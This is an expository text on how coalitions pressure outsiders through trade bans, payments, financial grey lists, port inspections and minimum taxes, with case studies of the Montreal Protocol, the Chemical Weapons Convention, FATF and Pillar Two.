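Economists have tested whether people reach the better outcome. In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2015) put German students in groups of five and let them vote on which of two games to play. In the ordinary game, contributing to a common pot cost a player 5 and gave everyone 2. In the tipping game, players who did not contribute got no share of the pot, so a player was better off contributing once enough others did. Each group voted four times and played five rounds after each vote.

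In one version, the tipping game could match the best possible result of the ordinary game. Eleven of 20 groups chose the tipping game at the first vote, the other nine switched to it at the second, and none went back. In another version, contributing in the tipping game cost 2 more, so even perfect cooperation fell short of the ordinary game's best result. All 20 groups began with the ordinary game, and ten never left it, although contributions in that game fell from 62 per cent in the first round to 5 per cent in the last.

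Every group that chose the tipping game came to cooperate fully. The ten groups that never tried it had done somewhat better in the ordinary game than the groups that switched, which made them less willing to give it up. A government may make a similar mistake if it holds out for an ideal agreement that nobody can enforce when a less efficient one that is easier to enforce is available. But the players could see one another's votes, and a majority was enough to reach the tipping point. Governments don't always have these advantages.

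In their 2019 paper, Barrett and Dannenberg tested trade penalties more directly, again with groups of five, a cost of 5 and a benefit of 2. Players voted on a rule that would make trade depend on contributing. Trading with another player was worth 3 in some groups and 1 in the rest. Contributing was in a player's interest only if at least three others contributed when trade was worth 3, or all four when it was worth 1. In half the groups, one vote was enough to impose the rule, and nobody had to contribute. In the other half, the rule needed three votes, or four where trade was worth less, and if it passed, those who had voted for it had to contribute for five rounds.

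| Value of a trade link | Rule for linking | Groups that tried it | Groups that then cooperated successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Any one player | 19 of 20 | 15 |
| 3 | Three players, who must contribute | 19 of 20 | Almost all |
| 1 | Any one player | 20 of 20 | Fewer than half |
| 1 | Four players, who must contribute | 15 of 20 | 15 |

Groups were slower to adopt the link under the collective rule. Where trade was worth less, 40 per cent adopted it at the first vote, while all groups did so when one player could impose it. But in 15 of the 18 cases in which a group under the one-player rule failed to coordinate, it either kept failing or gave up on the link. A majority vote alone did not help. *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), the published version of the study, concludes that success requires both a majority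 and a commitment by that majority.

In a less encouraging experiment, *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, Casari and Tavoni (2024) compared a simplified version of Nordhaus's club with voluntary contributions. The club increased cooperation, but the players' total gains were no larger. High participation alone therefore doesn't show that a penalty was worthwhile, because imposing it can use up the gains from extra cooperation.

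All these experiments used players with equal power and modest sums of money, so they are better evidence about how people choose between two outcomes than about how the EU or China would respond to a tariff. The results on that choice are fairly consistent. Groups coordinate well when they can see or guarantee that enough others will join, and often fail when they have to guess.

### Whether members would carry out the threat

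Cutting trade hurts the states that do it. With seven of the ten states in the coalition, each member would get a payoff of 9 if it kept trading with the three outsiders, but only 4.5 if it cut them off. The members recover the loss once the outsiders join and everyone gets 15. The outsiders will wait if they expect the members to drop the penalty first, and the members may do so.

As on the lake, carrying out this threat still harms the members less than ending restraint would. If nine members cut off one holdout, each would lose only 1.5, and if the holdout then joined, each would gain 2 a year.

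Nordhaus answers that a modest tariff, unlike an embargo, can benefit the countries that impose it. When a large market taxes imports, foreign sellers usually have to lower their prices to keep customers, so they bear part of the tax. If the tariff is low enough, the importing country gains more from these lower prices than it loses from reduced trade. Members would then have no reason to drop the tariff.

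That answer works only if outsiders do not retaliate, and the same reasoning gives them a motive to retaliate. Nordhaus therefore wanted countries to agree beforehand not to. Barrett and Dannenberg replied that such a promise is not credible, because governments keep their tariffs low mainly out of fear that others will raise theirs. A country that gave up the right to retaliate would lose its protection against other countries' tariffs.

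Retaliation can greatly increase the number of members a coalition needs before outsiders will join. Suppose that a tariff costs an outsider 1.5 for each member that imposes it, costs the members nothing, and draws no retaliation. A state would then break even by joining a coalition of two and clearly gain by joining a coalition of three. If outsiders retaliate and both sides lose 1.5, the coalition needs six members before the state will join. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's results suggest that a coalition can survive retaliation, but only if outsiders can't easily replace its founders' markets.

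Some states may be too large to penalise. After President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, Böhringer and Rutherford modelled an attempt by the EU and China to force it back with trade sanctions. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) reports their conclusion that the United States might be "too big to punish".

### The legal problem

WTO members have promised one another to limit tariffs, and a uniform penalty would conflict with those promises. It would tax goods because of how the exporting country produces things in general, regardless of the goods' own carbon content. It would also be the same for a country that narrowly missed the carbon price and one that did nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that a penalty should be proportionate.

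Nordhaus thought it unwise to fit the climate club into existing exceptions to trade law. He proposed amending the law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation, but that would require the consent of governments that expect to face the tariffs. He also warned that the open trading system took decades to build and that countries should risk it only if the climate benefits clearly justify doing so. If governments used such tariffs for every good cause, there could be little open trade left to withhold as a penalty.

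A coalition might have more legal leeway than a single state. In 2019, Barrett and Dannenberg described the WTO's position as ambiguous, but read its past rulings as more favourable to joint measures than to unilateral ones.

Members could also offer better market access instead of a penalty. They would lower tariffs among themselves and leave those on outsiders unchanged, as countries already do in preferential trade agreements. In 2018 President Emmanuel Macron of France urged governments to sign no more trade agreements with powers that do not respect the Paris Agreement. Lowering tariffs among members is less controversial than raising them on outsiders, but most tariffs are already low, so outsiders would lose much less by missing a further cut than by facing an increase.

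### Asking less of outsiders

Iverson proposes to avoid retaliation by making it cheaper to comply. A first tier of countries sets a high carbon price. All other countries form a second tier without having to sign anything, and they face tariffs unless they adopt a fixed fraction of that price. The first tier sets the fraction as high as it can without provoking a trade war.

The arrangement also gives first-tier members a reason to raise their own carbon price, because doing so raises the required price in every other country. Donors likewise give more when somebody else has promised to match their gift. The arrangement also uses cheap emissions cuts in the second tier that a small ordinary club would leave untouched.

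In Iverson's model, countries acting separately achieve 7 per cent of the ideal global cut in emissions. A club of only the United States and the EU raises this to 9 per cent. Adding a second tier of members, which must adopt 43 per cent of the founders' carbon price, raises it to 32 per cent. If the two founders do not cooperate with each other, perhaps because one is too big to punish, the figure falls to 16 per cent.

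Those gains depend on assumptions about how much pressure a country will accept before it retaliates, which is hard to know in advance. A first tier that misjudged this could start the trade war it meant to avoid. Iverson's design is useful mainly because it lets founders adjust how much they demand. A coalition with limited economic weight may achieve more by asking outsiders for a modest step they will take than by insisting on its own standard.

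Outsiders may also object that it is unfair for rich countries to use their markets to make poorer ones deal with a problem that the rich largely caused. Iverson accepts that the concern is valid but argues that somebody has to apply the pressure, and that second-tier countries gain most because they get a large reduction in climate damage at a lower carbon price. Nordhaus would have exempted the poorest countries until their incomes rose, but neither reply gives the countries under pressure a say in the rules.

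By contrast, the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets uses no sanctions. Brazil, China and the European Union launched it in Florence on 7 May 2026, with Canada, Britain, Turkey and several other countries as members. It concerns markets in which companies must by law hold permits for their emissions. The members are working on common ways to measure and report emissions and on making their national markets compatible.

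The coalition has considerable economic weight, but members don't have to commit to a carbon price, and countries that stay out lose no trade. By the logic of the ten states, nothing in it would tip a reluctant government into accepting a costly limit. Its common accounting could still make a later agreement easier, because members of a climate club would need a way to tell whether a country's carbon price meets the standard. The coalition has also brought in China and Brazil as leaders without threatening tariffs, whereas a club founded by the EU and the United States would have had to pressure both countries.

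## How trade bans and payments filled the ozone and chemical weapons treaties

Governments have never tried Nordhaus's climate club, but they did attach a trade ban to the Montreal Protocol, which every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The treaty limits chemicals that break down ozone, a gas in the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. These were mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. In 1987 the industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. The trade ban gave other states a reason to join, and in 1990 the parties added a fund to help poorer countries pay to replace the chemicals. Researchers still disagree about how much the ban and the fund each contributed to the growth in membership.

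### What Article 4 bans

The original text of UNEP's *Article 4* required parties to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The amended version, which UNEP also publishes, sets fixed dates and adds restrictions.

| Trade with non-parties | What parties must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of CFCs and halons | Ban them | From 1 January 1990 |
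| Exports of CFCs and halons | Ban them | From 1 January 1993 |
| Imports of goods containing them | Agree on a list, then ban the listed goods within a year of its taking effect | List due by 1 January 1992 |
| Imports of goods made with them but not containing them | Decide whether a ban is feasible | By 1 January 1994 |
| Technology for making or using them | Discourage exports and give no new subsidies or credits for them | No fixed date |

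The 1987 text banned only developing countries from exporting to non-parties. Industrial countries instead faced a rule on how they calculated their consumption (treaty text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR, East Germany's law gazette, 1989). Consumption was production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a country could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party would have a consumption of 100 tonnes instead of 80, so the sale would use up 20 tonnes of its own allowance. The amended text extended the export ban to every party.

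The rules on goods affected countries that did not sell the chemicals. The parties' list of goods, agreed in 1991, included car air conditioners, refrigerators, spray cans and insulation boards. A ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them would have gone much further, since electronics factories used CFCs to clean circuit boards. In 1993 the parties decided that such a ban was not feasible. A cleaned circuit board contains no CFCs, so a customs officer cannot tell how the factory cleaned it. By then exporters had faced the possibility of a ban for six years. South Korea, which exported cars, refrigerators and electronics, had joined in 1992.

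A non-party can escape the trade bans only if a meeting of the parties finds, from data the state submits, that it fully meets the treaty's limits and applies the trade ban itself. The exemption is useless to a free rider, because a state that qualifies already bears the burdens of membership.

The exemption also makes the ban easier to defend under trade law. De Anzizu (2023) argues in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that WTO rules allow such bans if they mirror the restrictions parties apply to one another. Nordhaus's uniform tariff would be harder to defend on that basis.

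Under Article 4, a party that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical, so each amendment that adds chemicals also adds a penalty for rejecting it. The WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* explains that these rules mattered less after the first four amendments achieved universal ratification in 2014. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 made them relevant again by limiting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced earlier coolants and do not harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. By January 2024, 156 parties had ratified it. Its trade ban starts only in 2033, so a government can still wait several years to ratify without losing any trade.

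### Why penalties needed payments beside them

A trade ban puts little pressure on a country that can make a chemical itself and sell it at home. China and India could do so, and their demand for refrigerators was growing. Developing countries had also done little to cause ozone depletion, and their governments had more urgent concerns.

The ten-state example shows why a payment can work where a penalty fails. Suppose nine states are members and the tenth is poor. Restraint costs it 5, as it does the others, but it values each state's restraint at only 0.5 instead of 2. Because it makes the controlled good itself, each trade link is worth only 0.3 to either side. If it stays out, it gets 4.5 from the others' restraint and loses 2.7 in trade, for a total of 1.8. If it joins, it gets 5 from all ten states' restraint and loses 5 by restraining itself, for a total of 0. It therefore stays out,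 even though it loses trade with all nine members.

A payment of 2 would change the tenth state's decision. Each of the nine members would pay about 0.22, gain 2 from the tenth state's restraint and recover 0.3 in trade. They would still gain if they paid several times as much, so the tenth state could hold out for more. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory paper on the treaty, argues that developing countries did not make full use of this bargaining position.

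The 1987 treaty offered developing countries only more time. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years. In June 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

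A committee of 14 states decides how to spend the fund's money. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) reports that the committee was stricter than the agencies carrying out the projects expected. At its third meeting, it rejected all their work programmes as confusing and overlapping. Much of the money went to companies in industrial countries for equipment, chemicals and expertise, which gave those companies a stake in the treaty's success.

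Waiting periods also create the risk that a state will enjoy open trade and financial help for ten years and then refuse to make the cuts when they fall due. The game-theory paper described the delay as a source of instability, and in 2000 DeSombre still thought that large developing countries might refuse to phase out the chemicals. They mostly did not refuse, and Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, found that developing countries on average began reducing their use before their limits took effect and stayed below those limits for most of the timetable.

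### From thirty parties to all of them

The small group of states that had ratified the treaty by January 1989 accounted for more than four-fifths of world consumption, well above the two-thirds that the participation clause required. As in the example with two large states, a small importer had reason to join from the start because most of its potential suppliers were members.

| Date | Parties, including the European Community or Union |
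|---|---|
| January 1989 | 30 |
| September 1999 | 170 |
| September 2009 | 196 |
| Today | 198 |

East Timor completed the protocol's membership when it joined in September 2009, and South Sudan and Palestine joined later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no state has used the protocol's withdrawal article.

The parties tightened the rules while membership was growing. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. But the parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the timetable for a chemical already on the list, and the change binds every party six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. Since 1990 the two-thirds has had to include majorities of both developing and industrial countries. The parties used this procedure to turn the 50 per cent cut in CFCs for industrial countries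 into a complete phase-out by 1996. DeSombre doubts that governments could have agreed on the later rules in 1985 or 1987.

The ozone treaty began with a moderate standard, and the parties raised it while more states were joining. A state that joined could not veto a faster timetable, and leaving would have exposed it to the trade ban. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended a different sequence, in which the most eager states set a demanding standard and others join later.

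### States that fall behind

A committee of ten parties handles cases in which a state may have broken the rules. Another party, the treaty's secretariat or the state itself can bring a case. The committee questions the state and recommends a response, and the full meeting of the parties decides. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) covers the committee's work through 1995.

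Most early cases concerned missing data. The committee invited governments to explain themselves in 16 cases of persistent failure to report, and four did not cooperate. Half of those it questioned brought some data to the meeting or sent it shortly before. Threatening to cut off Mauritania's money from the Multilateral Fund produced results almost immediately.

Harder cases came in 1995, when Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine reported that they were about to miss their limits. They counted as industrial countries, so the Multilateral Fund could not help them. The Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, offered to pay for projects in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, but only if the committee approved each country's plan for returning to compliance. The committee could then review their progress while money was at stake.

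Victor concluded that the committee by itself influenced only states that could comply fairly easily. It could not withhold trade or money on its own authority, partly because governments unsure they could meet strict limits did not want a strong procedure. The meeting of the parties can suspend a state's rights under the treaty in extreme cases.

The longer timetable for developing countries also made smuggling possible. Factories there could still make CFCs legally after industrial countries had banned them, and legal and illegal shipments looked much alike. American taxes on CFCs, which reached $5.35 a pound in 1995 for the most common types, made smuggling more profitable. Converting a car's air conditioner to a new coolant cost $200 to $800, so some garages bought illegal CFCs instead. In the mid-1990s, industry estimated that up to 20 per cent of the CFCs in use might have come from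 the black market. DeSombre expected the trade to shrink as old cars left the road.

A more serious violation came to light in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. In 2019 Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China. Lundberg and colleagues describe the production there as a violation of China's commitments. Also in 2019, the parties urged governments to find and stop illegal production and to report significant cases. China stepped up its inspections, and global emissions fell sharply.

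Article 4 did not prevent the violation, because it penalises trade with countries outside the treaty and China was a party. The treaty's reporting system also missed it, because governments supply their own figures. Scientists found it because CFC-11 escapes into the air and stays there for decades.

### What made states join

Negotiators later disagreed about the trade ban's purpose. Some thought it was mainly meant to bring in as many states as possible. Others thought it was meant to stop factories from moving to non-parties and that wide membership was a side effect. Both effects could encourage a government to join, so the negotiators' recollections of what they intended can't show which mattered more.

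The best evidence that states influenced one another comes from *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (Wagner, 2016). Wagner modelled ratification as a game in which each government decides in each period whether to join, and used actual ratification dates to estimate how much one state's decision affected others. According to *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of research on ratification, each ratification made ratifying more attractive to other states, which shortened the average time to ratify by 12 per cent, or 208 days. Trade and economic dependence explained more of the effect than reputation or fairness.

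Those figures imply that a typical state would otherwise have taken a little under five years to join. The influence of other states sped up ratification noticeably but was far from the only cause. Bellelli and colleagues also describe work by Neumayer covering six treaties and 175 countries. The amount a country traded helped predict ratification only for the three treaties that restrict trade, including the Montreal Protocol. This supports the view that the trade ban mattered, since trade would otherwise have helped predict ratification of the other three treaties too.

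By contrast, *Why Cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) found little sign that a country's largest trading partners influenced its decision to ratify, and also rejected free riding as a reason for staying out. Its model treats ratification as a yes-or-no choice, while Wagner's also uses the timing. If trade ties mainly affect when a state joins, Wagner's method is more likely to detect their effect.

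Countries would have cut CFC emissions somewhat without any treaty. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that the cuts of the late 1980s were consistent with each country acting in its own interest, and that national income explained much of the variation between them. This fits Barrett's view that industrial countries wanted a ban anyway. But the finding covers only the first cuts, and does little to explain why poorer states joined later or why every country eventually accepted a complete phase-out.

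The fund's effect is harder to isolate. Bellelli and colleagues cite studies of many environmental treaties which found that financial or technical help made ratification more likely. But the ozone treaty's fund began work between the import ban and the export ban, so the dates when countries joined cannot cleanly separate the effect of payments from that of penalties. The decisions of China and India are the strongest evidence that payments worked, since the ban threatened them less than it threatened small importers.

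Later trade agreements added to the pressure. Lundberg and colleagues counted 44 regional trade agreements with clauses on ozone-depleting chemicals or the protocol. Countries in these agreements ratified the protocol's amendments faster. Trade agreements without an ozone clause had a similar effect, perhaps because governments did not want to risk their new market access.

### Cheap substitutes and willing producers

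Companies developed replacements for CFCs because the ozone treaty promised a world market of customers who would have to buy them. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped looking for substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when negotiations were under way. DeSombre reports that many replacements sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced. The trade ban and the fund therefore deserve more credit for the treaty's success than they would if industry had already had cheap replacements, as is often claimed.

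*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tested this explanation by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 leading candidates to replace CFCs. It compared them with counts for other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. Few patents or articles on the substitutes appeared before 1987. In the main comparison, the protocol increased patents by 400 per cent and articles by 500 per cent. A second method gave increases of about 135 and 180 per cent.

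Patents rose gradually after 1987, whereas they would have jumped immediately if companies had been keeping a breakthrough secret until the treaty was signed. Some early cuts were cheap because factories could recycle CFCs or use less of them, but replacing CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners took years of testing.

Dugoua's results change how Barrett's theory applies to the treaty. As the theory predicts, governments may have agreed to the first cuts because they expected them to be cheap. Those cuts then led companies to develop better substitutes, which lowered the cost of the next round. A treaty can therefore achieve more than its first limits suggest, if those limits are binding and technology can improve.

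The main producers also had their own reasons to support international rules. American companies expected strict limits at home and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* notes that CFCs had come off patent by the late 1980s and no longer earned DuPont large profits, while replacements might. The companies that would lose CFC sales could thus profit from the phase-out, which is much less true of coal or oil producers.

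DeSombre concluded that the ozone treaty was a remarkable achievement under unusually favourable conditions. Scientists could settle the main uncertainties fairly quickly, and the chemicals were specific, man-made and had a limited range of uses. Copying the trade ban and the fund into a treaty on another subject may therefore not produce the same result, even if both were important to the ozone treaty.

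### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention also combined a ban with trade rules. Its parties may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. Many ingredients for these weapons also have peaceful uses, so the treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and restricts trade most for those with the fewest peaceful uses.

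| Schedule | Chemicals | Example | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons and ingredients with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent | Banned since 1997 |
| 2 | Chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Banned since April 2000 |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large amounts | Phosgene, used to make plastics and once used as a weapon | Exports allowed if the buyer's government certifies peaceful use |

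The Schedule 2 ban took effect three years after the treaty did, which gave governments outside the treaty a deadline to join. The ban mattered most in the United States, where the Senate had not yet approved the treaty in early 1997. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American industry group, had helped negotiators design inspections that would protect trade secrets. It now warned that staying out of the treaty could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it entered into force.

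The threatened loss was only about 1 per cent of American chemical exports, so it probably doesn't explain all of the industry's support. Chemical companies also wanted to distance themselves from poison gas. Their support weakened the argument that inspections would be too great a burden on business, much as DuPont's support had helped the ozone treaty.

Membership grew from 87 states in April 1997 to 141 by the end of 2000, 182 by the end of 2007 and 193 by 2018. Many states joined before the Schedule 2 ban began, which is consistent with governments acting to avoid it. But many later members had almost no chemical industry and little trade to lose. From 2003 the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, ran a campaign to recruit the remaining states and help them write the necessary laws. This campaign probably did more than the trade ban to bring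 in small states.

Payments played a smaller part in the Chemical Weapons Convention than in the ozone treaty. The convention has no equivalent of the Multilateral Fund, and states must generally pay to destroy their own weapons. Russia, which declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, was an important exception because the United States and other governments helped to build its destruction plants.

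### Conditions the two treaties share

Both treaties control goods that officials can define and count. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to limits on the production and consumption of named chemicals, which governments can measure more directly than damage to the ozone layer. Customs officers can likewise use the chemical weapons schedules to identify which shipments to stop. Officials could not identify goods made with CFCs as easily, and the parties gave up on banning them.

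Production was also concentrated enough for treaty members to control most of the trade. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and the large chemical exporters of Europe, North America and Japan joined both treaties early. Countries outside the treaties therefore had few non-members to buy from or sell to. If production had been more spread out, the same bans would mostly have moved trade to suppliers outside the treaties.

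Governments also had to be able to comply without losing too much. Substitutes and payments made this possible for CFCs, and most governments had no chemical weapons to give up. The Chemical Weapons Convention has made the least progress where governments think joining would weaken them militarily. Egypt and North Korea have not signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. Syria stayed out through 13 years of the Schedule 2 ban and joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had led the United States to threaten air strikes.

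## How coalitions reach outsiders through banks, ports and taxes

The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention put pressure on outside governments by banning trade in particular goods. A coalition can also regulate an outside state's companies. A company that sends money abroad, ships cargo or earns profits in many countries usually has to use the banks, ports or markets of coalition members. The members' rules apply to it there, even if its own government never agreed to them.

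### A small club that sets rules for banks

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income. The United States made it a crime in the 1980s, which left American banks with costs that their foreign competitors did not have, while criminals could still use banks abroad. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse described how the United States therefore took the problem to the G7, which created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) lists sixteen founders: the G7 countries, seven other European states, Australia and the European Commission.

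FATF now has about 40 members, including most large economies. Its standards are not legally binding. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow the same standards, and Morse says early pressure from FATF members helped bring this about.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, FATF also began to combat terrorist financing. The hijackers had received most of their money through ordinary bank transfers that no bank had flagged as suspicious. Fewer than ten countries had laws against financing terrorists in 2001. Only about 20 had strong laws in 2009, but more than 100 had them about six years later. Morse attributes much of this increase to FATF's lists of countries that fall short of its standards, which it has published in their current form since 2010.

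### From evaluation to the grey list

FATF and its regional bodies send teams to evaluate each country's laws and how well they work. A country with enough failing grades comes under review and gets time to improve. If it makes too little progress, a regional group drafts an action plan with the government. The government commits at a high political level to finish the plan by a deadline, and FATF puts the country on its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list. To get off the list, the country must complete its plan and pass an on-site visit, and FATF's members must then decide by consensus to remove it (FATF, 2025).

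FATF had reviewed 137 countries and territories by October 2024 and publicly named 112 of them, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence agency. Of those 112, 85 had reformed and left the process. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 in June 2026, including Haiti, Yemen, Kuwait and Monaco. Monaco and three others came off the list in October, leaving 18.

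A separate black list contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to require extra checks on business with Myanmar. Grey-listing is much milder. It does not by itself require banks to apply stricter checks to every customer linked to a grey-listed country, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*.

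### Why banks act without orders

Banks often apply stricter checks anyway. National laws require them to identify their customers and check risky ones more closely, but leave them to judge who is risky. A wrong judgement can be expensive. According to Morse, fines for such failures came to almost $2 billion in 2021, and the British bank Standard Chartered had to pay $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches. The grey list gives banks a simple measure of a country's risk from a source that regulators respect.

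Suppose a large bank earns $200,000 a year by handling foreign payments for a small bank in a country that FATF has just listed. Extra checks would cost $120,000 a year. The large bank also estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $100 million fine, an average cost of $100,000. It would now lose $20,000 a year on the relationship, so it closes the account or charges more.

Customers in the listed country then face slower and more expensive payments. Their banks lobby the government for stricter regulation, which banks rarely do. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad also pushed for reform. FATF has also pressured its own members, and once threatened to suspend Turkey for moving too slowly.

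### What a listing costs and what it changes

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which covers emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Missing data reduced the sample from 89 countries to 81 in the main analysis, and 28 of those had spent time on the list. Countries with weak laws often have other problems that put off investors, so Kida and Paetzold used a machine learning method to choose which of 2,842 variables to control for.

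They found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a confidence interval of 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. The data are quarterly, so a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion would receive about $1.9 billion less that quarter. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans all fell by similar amounts. The estimate ranged from 4.8 to 8.2 per cent, depending on how many quarters around the listing they counted.

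Lagarda and Verastegui found a smaller effect, a fall of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from adjustments that banks had already made during the evaluation, which may explain part of the difference. Kida and Paetzold cite one earlier study that found little effect on 38 tax havens and another that found listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad. A listing probably reduces inflows, but the evidence is uncertain and the IMF figure is at the high end of the estimates. Governments respond to the loss they expect, so the list could change laws even if the actual loss is modest.

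The effect on laws looks stronger. Morse compared countries' laws against terrorist financing and found that listed countries were eight times as likely as others to adopt a strong law. Five years after listing, almost all of them had one, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries. In 2009, none of the listed countries had a strong law, while about 20 per cent of the others did.

FATF also tells listed countries exactly what to fix, so this comparison alone can't show that financial pressure caused the difference. But the countries that relied most on cross-border banking acted fastest, as one would expect if the pressure came from banks. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, also found that international banks moved resources away from listed countries.

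It is much less clear that the new laws have reduced crime. Nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder. In October 2026, FATF's president said its evaluators had rated effectiveness as low for 84 per cent of the outcomes they assessed in the world's least developed countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. A government can pass a law to get off a list far more easily than it can train investigators and prosecutors.

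### Ports that inspect everyone's ships

A ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is mainly responsible for the ship's safety. Shipowners can choose almost any flag, and some registries attract them with lax supervision. A country could therefore stay out of a safety or pollution treaty and offer its flag to owners who want to avoid the rules.

Port state control, the inspection of foreign ships by the countries they visit, makes it much less useful to register a ship in a state that has not joined a treaty. A ship in harbour is within the port state's territory. The main treaties on ship safety, pollution and seafarers' working conditions require parties to give the ships of non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than those of parties. An inspector in Rotterdam can hold a ship to a treaty that its flag state never ratified, and detain it until the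 owner has fixed any serious faults.

A single strict port would risk losing business to its neighbours, so maritime authorities coordinate by region. The oldest agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) of 1982, covers Europe and the North Atlantic. Its members can inspect any visiting ship, but they share their findings and use them to inspect ships with poor records more often. The Paris MoU also sorts flags into white, grey and black lists by how their ships perform. A poor ranking brings more inspections for every ship under that flag, so careful owners have a reason to leave a lax registry.

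In 2025 the Paris MoU's members carried out 16,474 inspections, detained ships 688 times and issued 19 port bans, according to Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non-compliance*. Fire safety faults were the most common. The Tokyo MOU, the equivalent agreement for Asia and the Pacific, reported a record 35,546 inspections in its *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. LMITAC (2026) puts the Tokyo MOU's detentions at 1,255, or about 3.5 per cent of inspections, and the worldwide total at around 75,000 inspections a year.

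The Paris detention rate rose from 3.81 per cent in 2023 to 4.18 per cent in 2025. The Black Sea rate reached 9.07 per cent, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. A higher rate can mean that ships are worse or that inspectors have become better at picking bad ones, so these figures are a better measure of how active inspectors are than of how safe shipping is.

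Owners can also cheat. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that a growing number of ships carry fake registrations and safety certificates, and that the Paris MoU is writing guidance on handling them. Members cannot inspect ships that never call at their ports.

### Taxing what another state leaves untaxed

Large companies can cut their tax bills by recording profits in countries with very low rates, and governments have competed to attract them. In 2021 about 140 governments convened by the OECD agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for multinational groups with a worldwide turnover of at least €750 million. Each government puts the scheme, known as Pillar Two, into its national law.

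Suppose a company earns 100 million in a tax haven that charges 5 per cent. It pays 5 million there, 10 million short of the minimum. The haven has the first chance to collect the difference, through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the country where the company has its headquarters can collect it under the income inclusion rule. If that country has not adopted the scheme either, other countries where the company has subsidiaries can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule. (The example ignores a deduction for wages and physical assets.)

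| Who has adopted the scheme | Haven collects | Other countries collect | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 million | 0 | 5 million |
| Only the headquarters country | 5 million | 10 million | 15 million |
| Only a third country with a subsidiary | 5 million | 10 million | 15 million |
| The haven, with or without the others | 15 million | 0 | 15 million |

Once another country adopts the scheme, the haven's low rate no longer saves this company money, and the haven gives up 10 million in tax without gaining anything in return.

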